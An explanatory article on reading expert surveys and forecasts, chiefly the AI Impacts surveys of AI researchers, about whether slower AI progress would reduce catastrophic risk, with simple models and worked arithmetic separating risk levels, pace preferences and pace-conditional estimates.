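# Do experts think slower AI progress would reduce catastrophic risk? How to read the surveys and forecasts

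## The question, the respondents and the kinds of answer

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a much-cited survey of researchers who have published at leading artificial intelligence (AI) conferences. The research group AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the December 2024 round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts also asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

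A researcher can give both answers without contradicting herself, even though a one-in-ten chance of ending human civilisation seems an obvious reason to want slower progress. She may think the danger is the same at any speed, or that slower progress would reduce it slightly but delay medical advances until too late for many patients. We can't tell which she believes, because nobody asked her how much slower progress would change the danger.

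The missing number is the probability that a catastrophe would happen at the present pace of AI progress and that a slower pace would avert it. Definitions of "catastrophe" also vary between questionnaires. Some cover extinction alone, some add permanent disempowerment, and some count the death of a stated share of humanity, so their figures are not interchangeable.

### Why more time could help

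The case for slowing down starts from a gap between work that makes AI systems more capable and work on alignment, which tries to make them do what people intend, even when they can do things their makers no longer fully understand. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company, wrote that researchers did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and were not clearly on track to solve the problem. If capabilities grew more slowly, alignment researchers would have more time to work before dangerous systems arrived.

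Institutions need time as well, because laws take years to draft and inspectors have to learn what to inspect. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, argues that industry, government and society may need the option to gain time to address new risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight.

How much a delay would reduce the risk is a separate question. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a company that divides its computing power among paying customers, capabilities research and safety research. Safety knowledge accumulates in this model, so what researchers learn now also protects against later, stronger systems. The delay needed to remove a good deal of danger depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. It is short if the research is productive and can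 be years if the research is weak.

In Gan's model, going slowly also increases one kind of risk. Each step to a stronger system is dangerous because nobody yet knows that system's properties, and the danger from these steps depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. Having a capable system in use at all adds a second danger, which builds up month by month. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it increases this second danger. It lowers the total risk only if people learn enough in the extra months to outweigh that increase.

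### The three cases

Suppose a school moves a student's exam back by two weeks. If she already knows the material, she would pass on either date. If she is halfway through the textbook, the two weeks may turn a fail into a pass. If she has been studying the wrong textbook and nobody notices, she fails even with the extra time.

AI could go the same three ways. Alignment may be easy enough, or institutions quick enough, that things go well at the present pace. The problem may be solvable, but the solution would come a year or two too late at that pace. Or the problem may be too hard to solve in any amount of time that a slowdown would realistically provide. A slowdown prevents a catastrophe only in the middle case.

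How much a slowdown would reduce the risk is a separate question from how high the risk is, and people often confuse the two. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, who argue that everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. On that view, a modest slowdown that doesn't change the methods would save almost nobody. Someone who puts the risk at a tenth of their level could expect the same slowdown to help far more, if she thinks alignment researchers are a year short of a solution.

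The size of the middle band also depends on the length of the delay. Two extra weeks would not help the student with the wrong textbook, but over a year somebody would probably notice the mistake. Similarly, a delay long enough for researchers to find different methods might avert catastrophe in cases where a brief one would not. An estimate of the middle band therefore means little unless the respondent knows how much slower progress would be, and for how long.

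### What "slower" can mean

The simplest meaning of "slowdown" is a lower rate of progress everywhere, and the word has that meaning here unless qualified. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* uses the same idea in its question about the preferred pace, which includes the instruction "Assume any change in speed affects all projects equally." This excludes rivalry from the question, because no project would fall behind the others by slowing down.

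A pause stops AI capabilities from growing for a period, after which growth resumes. Its effect depends largely on what companies do with their computing power in the meantime. In one version, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, all of it goes to serving customers. This gives institutions time, but the companies' own safety research stops too. In Gan's variant, the computing power that capability research would have used goes to safety research instead. A respondent who favours "a pause" could have either version in mind.

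Other proposals would halt progress until some condition holds, with no end date. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, has raised the possibility of temporarily restricting further capability gains if safety measures cannot keep up. The AI Futures Project proposes a related idea, a cap on the chance of catastrophe that each company may run per month (1% in its example), as judged by outside assessors. In Gan's version of the cap, a company near the limit slows just enough to stay under it. Conditional halts are awkward to ask about because, if the condition is solid evidence of safety, a halt that lasts until it is met averts the catastrophe almost by definition, and the respondent ends up estimating whether the halt would hold.

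Finally, one company or country may slow down while the others carry on. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure against doing this. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the rival is less careful, slowing alone could cause a catastrophe that the present pace would have avoided. The three cases above don't include this outcome. But Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and that they could stop unilaterally, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

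One person can therefore believe that a worldwide slowdown would greatly reduce the risk and that a slowdown in a single country would raise it, so an answer about one kind of slowdown should not count as evidence about another.

### The respondents

Most of the evidence comes from four groups of people, and they know different things.

AI Impacts surveys AI researchers, writing to every author it can reach from a handful of leading conferences and, since 2023, one journal. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) note that these researchers know the technology and how it has progressed, but concede that the respondents may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI's course. Few of them specialise in AI risk. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, only about one in ten respondents in 2023 called the social impacts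 of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. The group's strength is its breadth. Its members did not enter the field out of alarm, and the invitation does not mention risk, so most of them probably do not answer in order to register a view on it.

AI safety specialists study how an AI system might escape human control and how to prevent it, so they are the people most likely to be able to judge what another year of safety research would achieve. But many entered the field because they already thought the danger was large, and they now talk mostly to each other, so twenty specialists who agree may amount to only three or four independent opinions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world, many of whose premises remain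 hotly contested.

Superforecasters have a record of accuracy on questions that resolve within a few years, such as elections and conflicts. They have practice in turning a vague worry into a number and in not changing that number just because the news is exciting. It is unclear whether this skill carries over to an unprecedented event that may be decades away. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that the field lacks resolved forecasts, whose known outcomes could be used to check a forecaster's accuracy. Superforecasters also have no special knowledge of alignment, so they have to decide which specialists to believe.

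Staff at the AI companies see systems and data that nobody else does. In November 2026 the research group METR concluded, after 11 weeks inside Anthropic, that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly cannot judge how good it is. Anyone estimating the effect of a change of pace would want to know the current pace, and company staff are the people most likely to know it. But they are hard to survey. The AI Impacts team thinks its sample contains too few of them, because their employers publish less and less at the venues it samples from. Those who speak in public are self-selected, and their salaries depend on the industry. In a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious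 of her because the company pays her. Palisade admits that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

The groups overlap (Hubinger belongs to two of them), and none specialises in how governments would use an extra year, which is half of the case for slowing down. Better information may not bring agreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk.

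### Preferences, risk levels and pace-conditional estimates

In a preference question, respondents choose the pace or policy they favour. One example is the AI Impacts question about optimism for humanity's future. This single choice combines everything the respondent cares about, including cures, wealth, jobs and the danger of catastrophe, and it contains no probability. Someone might choose "slower" because they worry about extinction or because they worry about faked videos.

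A risk level is a probability of catastrophe with no condition on the pace of progress. AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which examines how language models answer the same question, reprints the wording. The question doesn't mention speed, so respondents have to assume a pace of their own. One respondent may give a low number because she expects governments to step in and slow the technology, in which case her answer already includes the benefit of a slowdown. Another may give the same number because he thinks the technology is harmless at any speed.

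A pace-conditional estimate is a probability of catastrophe that assumes a stated pace, delay or policy. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes one personal estimate without such an assumption and one with it. Irving put the risk of human extinction at approximately 50%, with no condition or time limit in the statement cited. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. To see how much Williams thinks slowing down would reduce the risk, we would also need his estimate for the same three years with a coordinated slowdown.

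A decision about pace requires such pairs, which are the rarest of the three kinds of answer. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, because a forecast that an event has a 20% chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a given action would change that chance.

Some researchers do ask for estimates under two scenarios, though on related questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks experts and superforecasters to predict the spread of authoritarian government, both without conditions and assuming rapid AI progress. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the likelihood of catastrophic harm both under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. Those mitigations are safeguards unrelated to the speed of AI progress, and the threshold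 for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction.

Even a question that specifies the pace of AI progress can fail to measure whether a deliberate slowdown would reduce risk. Progress might be slow because of a technical obstacle or because governments held back systems that companies already knew how to build, and those two worlds differ in many ways. A forecaster who imagines a technical obstacle may give a low risk for reasons unrelated to the benefits of extra time. To measure those benefits, an interviewer would have to describe a deliberate slowdown, including its size and who takes part, and then ask the same person how likely the same catastrophe is by the same date, both under that slowdown and at the present pace.

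## Working out what each kind of answer can show

The exam example can be written as arithmetic. Let N be the years of preparation needed to make advanced AI safe, counting both alignment research and the work of governments. Let A be the years available for it at the present pace, and d the years a slowdown would add. Things go well if N is no greater than A. Nobody knows N or A, so a respondent has to spread her probability over the possible values of both.

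At the present pace, her probability of catastrophe is P(N > A). With the slowdown, and if nothing else changes, it is P(N > A + d). The difference between the two is the middle band:

band = P(A < N ≤ A + d)

In every case in the band, N is greater than A, so the case already counts towards the present risk, and the band can't be larger than that risk. Someone who puts the risk at 3% can't consistently think a slowdown would avert catastrophe in 5% of cases.

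This way of thinking has a precedent in work on how to choose between research problems. In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed that each problem has a difficulty, D, and is solved completely with D resources but not at all with fewer. He had in mind problems whose difficulty we may not know even to within a factor of ten, such as fusion reactors, unproved conjectures and machine superintelligence. When the question is whether slower AI progress would reduce risk, the resource is time.

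Suppose a respondent thinks there is an 80% chance that preparation will finish in time with or without a slowdown, an 8% chance that it will finish in time only with one, and a 12% chance that it will finish too late either way. Her estimate of the risk without a slowdown is 20%, and the extra time alone would reduce it to 12%.

### The danger that a slowdown adds

A slowdown also has dangers of its own, such as a careless rival taking the lead or risky systems staying in use for longer. Let h be the probability of a catastrophe that the slowdown causes and that the present pace would have avoided. Then:

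risk with the slowdown = P(N > A + d) + h

fall in risk = band − h

If the respondent puts h at 2 percentage points, the slowdown reduces her risk from 20% to 14%, a net 6 points.

| Case | Probability | At the present pace | With the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation finishes in time anyway | 80% | No catastrophe | Catastrophe in 2 of the 80 points |
| Preparation finishes only with extra time (the band) | 8% | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
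| Preparation comes too late either way | 12% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Total risk | | 20% | 14% |

(The table puts all of h in the top row. A side effect could also strike in the band and cancel a rescue, but if it were as likely there as in the top row, it would remove only 0.2 points.)

The size of h depends heavily on when the slowdown happens. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period of AI development lasts 18 months at full speed. A one-year pause at the start adds only about one percentage point of risk from waiting, because the systems in use then are still weak. Near the end, the systems are dangerous and little development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer, so a pause that begins after about month 16 increases the total risk, even if safety research continues at its usual rate. These figures come from Gan's assumptions, not from measurements, but the same pattern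 would appear in any model where danger rises steeply with capability.

Some of the dangers of waiting have nothing to do with AI. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that an aligned superintelligence could protect people from other threats, so each year without one leaves them exposed. He guesses, very roughly, that a year of alignment research removes one percentage point of AI risk. Natural threats such as asteroids and supervolcanoes add only about 0.0001 points a year, too little to matter. He worries more about future technologies such as synthetic biology. These risks count towards h only if a question asks about human extinction from any cause, not just from AI.

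### Longer delays and faster progress

A longer delay widens the band because more possible values of N fall between A and A + d. How quickly it widens depends on how the respondent spreads her probability.

For problems of very uncertain difficulty, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible difficulty, x years, and the highest, y years. The chance that z years are enough is then log(z/x) / log(y/x). Each doubling of the total time adds the same probability, so each extra year adds less than the one before.

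Suppose N is somewhere between 1.6 and 16 years, and A is 10 years. The chance of being ready in time is log(10/1.6) / log(16/1.6), or about 80%. Two more years raise it to about 88%, which gives the 8-point band in the example. If each year of delay also adds one point to h, longer delays look like this:

| Length of delay | Band | h | Net fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 points | 1 point | 3 points |
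| 2 years | 8 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| 4 years | 15 points | 4 points | 11 points |
| 6 years | 20 points | 6 points | 14 points |
| 8 years | 20 points | 8 points | 12 points |

The band stops growing at six years because it then covers the whole of the present risk, so further delay only adds danger. The table is optimistic in assuming that 16 years would always be enough. If some cases can't be solved in any amount of time, the band levels off below the present risk.

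McAleese assumes that risk falls linearly. He starts from a 50% risk if superintelligence had arrived in 2022 and subtracts one percentage point for every year of research. Researchers may solve the easiest problems first, which would make later years less productive. But more people are joining the field, and experiments become more relevant as the systems available for testing become more like the eventual superintelligence. McAleese guesses that these effects roughly cancel out. If he is right, the fifth year of delay reduces risk by as much as the first.

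The band for a speed-up lies below A and contains the cases in which preparation would finish in time at the present pace but not at a faster one. If faster progress cut the ten years to eight, the chance of being ready would fall from 80% to 70%, so this band would be 10 points wide.

The present risk doesn't limit the size of this band, because its cases come from the 80% that would otherwise go well. Someone who thinks the risk is 1% now but would be 30% if progress were much faster has strong reasons to oppose a speed-up, even though, by their own estimate, a slowdown could reduce the risk by at most one percentage point. Opposition to faster progress is therefore poor evidence that slower progress would help.

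### What the answers reveal about the band

A risk level sets an upper limit on the band. If we know only that the respondent in the example puts the risk at 20%, her band could be anything from zero to 20 points.

Even the ceiling is slightly uncertain if her answer already allows for a slowdown. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that governments will impose the slowdown anyway, her overall risk is 17%, halfway between 20% without the slowdown and 14% with it. A reader who takes 17% as the ceiling will set it 3 points too low. Published estimates can have a similar problem. McAleese notes that the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of a 10% existential risk from AI this century already assumes that humanity will make a serious effort to reduce it.

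A preference for faster or slower AI progress is weaker evidence of whether an expert thinks slowing down would reduce catastrophic risk. Sarma and colleagues observe that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may still reach different conclusions, because they weigh security against innovation differently. Two people who care only about staying alive can also disagree despite accepting the same forecasts.

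In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting may make the operation safer, but the patient may die first. In his simplest model, a successful superintelligence would raise the average person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400. Launching it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy unless the chance of annihilation was above about 97%. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, and someone who also cares about future generations could accept much longer delays.

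His reasoning also applies to the example, where the two-year slowdown raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80% to 86%. For someone who wants to live to see that outcome, the slowdown helps only if their chance of surviving the extra two years is above 80/86, or about 93%. On that basis, a healthy 30-year-old should choose the slower pace and a patient with a one-in-ten chance of dying within two years should choose the present pace, even though they agree on every probability in the table.

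If we somehow knew that a respondent had considered only the risk of catastrophe, her preference would show whether she expects a slowdown to raise or lower that risk. Choosing "slower" over the present pace would show that she thinks the band is larger than h, but not how much larger. She might expect the slowdown to lower the risk by a tenth of a point or by 15 points.

A pace-conditional pair gives the size of the net change in risk that a respondent expects. If she answers 20% and 14%, she expects a net reduction of 6 points. Her band must be at least 6 points, since h can't be negative, and at most 20, since her present risk is 20%. An interviewer would also have to ask her about h to find out that her band is exactly 8 points.

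A respondent who gives two equal estimates may still think extra time is useful, because they may put 5 points in the band and 5 in h. The net figure of zero is enough for a decision about that particular slowdown. But anyone designing a better slowdown would want to know both numbers, because a change that removed most of h would make the policy useful.

### Why a third of the people is not a third of the probability

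Suppose a third of AI researchers prefer slower progress. That third is a share of people, so it doesn't mean there is about a one-in-three chance that slowing down would prevent a catastrophe. That chance is a probability each researcher would have to estimate, and their estimates need not be close to a third.

Economists have long warned against a related mistake, confusing disagreement among forecasters with uncertainty. *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (Zarnowitz and Lambros, 1987) distinguishes consensus, how closely different people's predictions agree, from uncertainty, how widely each person spreads her own probabilities. If ten economists all predict 2% inflation but each thinks anything from −1% to 5% is possible, they agree completely but are all very unsure. If five confidently predict 1% and the other five 4%, they disagree a great deal even though each is confident.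 In the paper's survey data, disagreement tended to understate uncertainty.

Both kinds of spread end up in a pooled forecast, which averages everyone's probabilities. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), in *Surveys of Professionals*, give the formula:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance between their central predictions

So a pooled forecast could be wide because the forecasters are uncertain, because they disagree, or both. Clements and colleagues add that disagreement may be unrelated to uncertainty, or even negatively related to it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends reporting the AI Impacts survey with separate ranges for the uncertainty in the combined forecast and the disagreement among researchers.

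With a preference question, the problem is worse, since respondents give no probabilities to pool. To get from preferences to an average band, we would need to know how large a band the people behind each answer have in mind:

average band = (share choosing "slower" × their average band) + (share choosing "current" × their average band) + (share choosing "faster" × their average band)

A survey of preferences supplies the three shares and none of the bands.

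An example with two imaginary conferences, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, shows how much this matters. Each has 300 researchers, of whom 100 prefer slower progress, 100 prefer the current pace and 100 prefer faster progress. They all choose a pace only by its effect on the risk of catastrophe, and they all put the present risk at 25%. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Preferred pace | Band in Lisbon | h in Lisbon | Band in Oslo | h in Oslo |
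|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower | 2 | 0.5 | 20 | 3 |
| Current | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6 | 7 |
| Faster | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 10 | 6 |

The Lisbon researchers think alignment is either easy enough to finish with years to spare or so hard that a few more years won't help. Those who want to slow down expect only a small improvement from it. Most people in Oslo think time matters a great deal, but many also expect a slowdown to go badly. Some of them want faster progress because they think it would avoid more danger than it would create.

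A survey that covered only preferences and risk levels would get identical results in both cities, although the average band is more than ten times as large in Oslo. If the survey also covered the risk under a slowdown, the average answer would be 24.7% in Lisbon and 21% in Oslo, for net reductions of 0.3 and 4 points. These reductions still understate the band, especially in Oslo, where h offsets 6 of the 10 points.

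A group with more support for slowing down can have a smaller band. In both of these examples, only the people who want slower progress put any points in the band. If they are 90% of the group and each puts in half a point, the group's average is 0.45 points. If they are 10% of the group and each puts in 20 points, the average is 2 points.

The result also depends on whether the average is a mean or a median. In Oslo the mean band is 10 points but the median is 6, because a third of the researchers gave much larger numbers than the others. Adamczewski found similar gaps in researchers' forecasts of when AI could do every job. For some dates, their answers clustered near 0% and 100%. A median may describe a typical respondent, but it doesn't show how much a minority's views would move the pooled probability.

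### Where the model is too simple

Real preparation is rarely complete. In Gan's model, each month of safety research at the usual rate removes about 8% of all later danger, but never all of it. The subtraction still works. Suppose a respondent gives a scenario a 10% chance and thinks two more years would reduce the risk within it from 50% to 30%. That scenario accounts for 2 percentage points of the fall in her total risk. But she can no longer sort it into one of the three cases, so she may find a direct question about the band hard to answer.

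Catastrophes also vary in size. Extra time might turn an event that would have killed everyone into one that kills a tenth of humanity. That counts as a success if the question is about extinction, but not if it is about mass death.

The model also assumes that each year of delay adds a year of preparation, which may not be true. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows at half its usual rate during a pause if all computing power goes to customers, and at more than twice its usual rate if safety research gets the capability researchers' share of that power. With the numbers used above for N and A, a two-year pause provides one year of preparation and a 4-point band in the first case, and more than four years and a band of about 16 points in the second. If h is 2 points in both cases, the net benefit is 2 points in the first and about 14 in the second. If nobody learns anything during the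 pause, the band disappears and the risk rises from 20% to 22%.

Knowledge can also go out of date. Gan considers a case where half of it becomes useless by the end of the dangerous period, while stronger models make safety research three times as productive. In that case, the best time to begin a one-year pause moves from the start of the period to about nine months in.

Finally, N may depend on the pace of AI progress. If AI systems do much of the alignment research, slowing their progress also slows the research. If a two-year slowdown makes the necessary preparation take one year longer, it gains only one year, and the band in the example shrinks from 8 points to 4. If preparation takes two years longer, the band falls to zero. But a slowdown also gives more people time to join the field, which could reduce N. For many of the settings he tries, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level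 AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. A respondent who shares his view could give a large band for two extra years at that point and almost none for two extra years now, so she wouldn't know how to answer a question that mentions only "two years".

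## Reading the surveys of AI researchers on their preferred pace

In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked respondents which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them feel "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. They chose between "much slower", "somewhat slower", "current speed", "somewhat faster" and "much faster". The five years are how long the slower or faster period would last, not how much time for preparation it would add.

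### How a respondent might read the wording

The assumption about all projects excludes rivalry from the question, which removes one of the largest parts of h, the danger that a slowdown itself adds. Other parts remain, such as the danger from risky systems staying in use for longer.

The assumption also leaves the question open to two reasonable readings, because alignment research is a project too. Suppose advanced AI is 10 years away and alignment needs 12 years. One researcher takes "all projects" literally and imagines everything in AI taking a quarter longer. Advanced AI then arrives in 12.5 years, but alignment takes 15 years and still comes too late. Only people outside AI, such as legislators, gain any time. Another researcher assumes that alignment work continues at full speed. It finishes after 12 years, six months before advanced AI arrives, and the slowdown prevents a catastrophe.

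The question's five-year window may also miss the period that matters most. In the same survey, researchers forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast in October 2023 was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so most of the probability lay well beyond the window. Portfolio reports that by December 2024 the 50% date had moved to 2042. The median respondent in 2023 also saw a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Someone who mainly wants a slow pace then, when the systems are most dangerous, may have no strong view about the five years after the survey, and could choose "current speed" while still thinking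 a later slowdown would save a great many people.

### Who answered and what they chose

For the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected email addresses for 20,066 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues. It first ran a trial, offering $50 to one group of 1,003 researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts offered everyone $50. It received responses from 2,778 of the 18,459 working addresses, or 15%.

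Most of these people were not asked about pace. To keep the questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each respondent a random selection of questions, and 675 people answered this one. The question was probably new in 2023, because Grace and colleagues report only that year's results for it. For questions that AI Impacts had asked before, such as those on extinction and safety research, they include the earlier results too.

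The next round went out in December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts had 1,580 respondents, the number in the title of its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Preferred pace | October 2023 | Number of people in 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 32 | 9% |
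| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | 202 | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 182 | 29% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% | 154 | 34% (both "faster" answers) |
| Much faster | 15.6% | 105 | |

(The numbers of people follow from the percentages. The 25% is what remains of the 34% who wanted a slower pace after subtracting the 9% who wanted a much slower one.)

In 2023, 38.4% of respondents wanted faster progress and 34.7% wanted slower. With 675 respondents, the margin of error on the 3.7-point gap is more than ±6 points, so the survey doesn't show which group was larger among AI researchers in general. Only about one in five respondents chose one of the two extreme options.

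The 2024 figures need more care because Portfolio's three totals add up to 97%. Rounding can't explain the missing 3%, even if someone rounded all five answers before adding them. The gap might be people who gave no opinion, or one of the totals might be wrong. If all of it belonged to the "slower" group, that group would lead by 37% to 34%, which is still too small a difference to be conclusive. The safest reading is that the researchers split into three groups of roughly similar size in both rounds.

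The clearest change is the rise in "much slower" from about 5% to 9%. If AI Impacts put the question to the same proportion of respondents as in 2023, about 380 people answered it in 2024, and a rise this large would be unlikely to come from chance alone. But the total share who preferred slower progress stayed the same, so "somewhat slower" must have fallen by about as much as "much slower" rose.

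The rate that "current speed" refers to also changes over time. Most respondents in 2023 said that progress in their own area of AI had been faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first. If that acceleration continued, a researcher whose preferred absolute rate of progress stayed the same could have answered "current speed" in 2023 and "somewhat slower" in 2024.

### What the same researchers said about the risk

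In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of its question about extinction, and each respondent saw at most one. All three cover extinction or a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power, but they differ in the cause or the period they specify.

| Version of the question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
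| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

(Loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction, so its higher figures probably reflect the wording.)

Respondents also got a broader question, in which they divided 100% between five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2023. It had been 5% in 2016 and in 2022 as well, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

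In 2024 the median answer to the first version in the table doubled to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when only a few answers change. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered at least 10%, depending on the version. In 2024 the share was 51% across all three versions combined, just enough to put the median at 10%.

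Those 1,489 people put the risk at 18.2% on average, and 26% of them put it at 25% or more. Nobody can consistently expect a slowdown to remove more risk than she thinks there is now. So if these researchers are consistent, they think on average that a slowdown would avert a catastrophe in at most 18 cases out of 100, and the true figure could be much lower.

The mean also depends heavily on a minority. The commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the December 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%. Even if everyone in the lower three quarters gave the highest answer those percentiles allow, they would contribute only 9 points to the mean. The most worried quarter must contribute the other 9 or more, so their average answer is at least 36%. A quarter of researchers put the risk at 1% or less, so they can't think that slowing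 down from the present pace would lower it by more than one percentage point.

### Do the most worried researchers want to slow down?

If preferred pace were unrelated to perceived risk, the third of researchers who want slower progress would account for about a third of the total perceived risk, or 6 of the 18 points. If the most worried quarter all wanted slower progress, that same third would account for at least 9 points. Supporters of a slowdown could contribute at most those 6 or 9 points to the average band.

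The published percentages give only a rough idea of how many researchers see a substantial risk but don't want slower progress. In 2024, 51% put the risk of extinction or something comparable at 10% or more, and at most 37% wanted slower progress, counting the 3% missing from the published figures. If the people who answered each question are typical of the whole sample, at least 14% of researchers see that much risk and still don't choose a slower pace. The true share could be much higher.

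Of these researchers, only those who think extra time would make no difference have a band near zero. The rest may expect a slowdown to create as much danger as it removes, or may want the benefits of AI sooner and accept the risk.

Grace and colleagues compare different groups' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, how good or bad it will be and how likely extinction is, but not their preferred pace. The closest result is that respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, while those who had thought "little" or "very little" about them gave 5%. Grace and colleagues say of a similar comparison that thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but warn that people may also think about it because they are already worried. Even if the first explanation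 is right, the result would show only that reflection raises people's estimates of the risk, not whether it makes them think the risk depends on speed.

Anyone could make the missing comparison for 2023 in a spreadsheet, because AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses. All but 74 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about long-run effects, so at least 601 of the 675 people who chose a pace also gave a probability for "extremely bad" outcomes. According to AI Impacts, everyone who finished the survey also got one of the more direct questions about extinction.

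A table of respondents' preferred pace against their risk estimates would show the most that each group could expect slower progress to reduce risk. Suppose people who want slower progress put the risk at 30% on average and everyone else put it at 12%. The first group could then expect an average reduction of up to 30 percentage points, and the second up to 12. The reductions they actually expect could still be close to zero in both groups, because no survey question links a change of pace to a change in risk.

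### Is alignment the kind of problem that time solves?

In 2023, AI Impacts showed survey respondents a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then asked them three questions about alignment. Russell argues that a system optimising for some of the things people care about will often push the others to extreme values, like a genie who grants exactly what you asked for. Of the 1,322 respondents who rated the importance of this problem, 54% called it very important or among the most important in the field.

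Of 1,274 respondents, 57% thought the problem was harder than other problems in AI, and 21% of the total chose "much harder". Another 13% thought it was easier.

Thinking that alignment is harder can either widen the band or narrow it. Suppose again that advanced AI is ten years away and a slowdown would add two years. A researcher who thinks alignment needs nine years expects things to go well without a slowdown. If she raises her estimate to 11, she will think a slowdown would prevent a catastrophe, but if she raises it to 14, she will think the slowdown is too short to help. A group that thinks alignment is hard may therefore have a large band, or may mostly think that two more years would be useless. AI Impacts' respondents compared the difficulty of alignment with that of other AI problems and didn't say how many years it would take, so we can't tell which is true of them.

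Their answers on the value of present work are a little more relevant, because extra years only help if people can use them. Of 1,321 respondents, 31% thought working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other AI problems, 30% thought it was less valuable and 39% thought it was about equal. That is surprisingly lukewarm for a problem that most of them consider both important and hard. One explanation is that many researchers think the useful experiments must wait for more capable systems. If so, they should expect little from a slowdown now and more from one after those systems exist. But this is hard to confirm because the question compares alignment with other AI problems. A researcher may think alignment work is going well and still believe that work on medical AI is more valuable.

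### Why wanting more safety research is weak evidence

Respondents disagreed about pace, but most of them wanted more research on AI safety. In 2023, 70% of 1,329 respondents said that society should prioritise this research more than it does now, including 34% who said "much more". Portfolio reports that 72% wanted more or much more in 2024. This doesn't necessarily mean that most researchers think the world needs more time to prepare, even though research is a large part of preparation.

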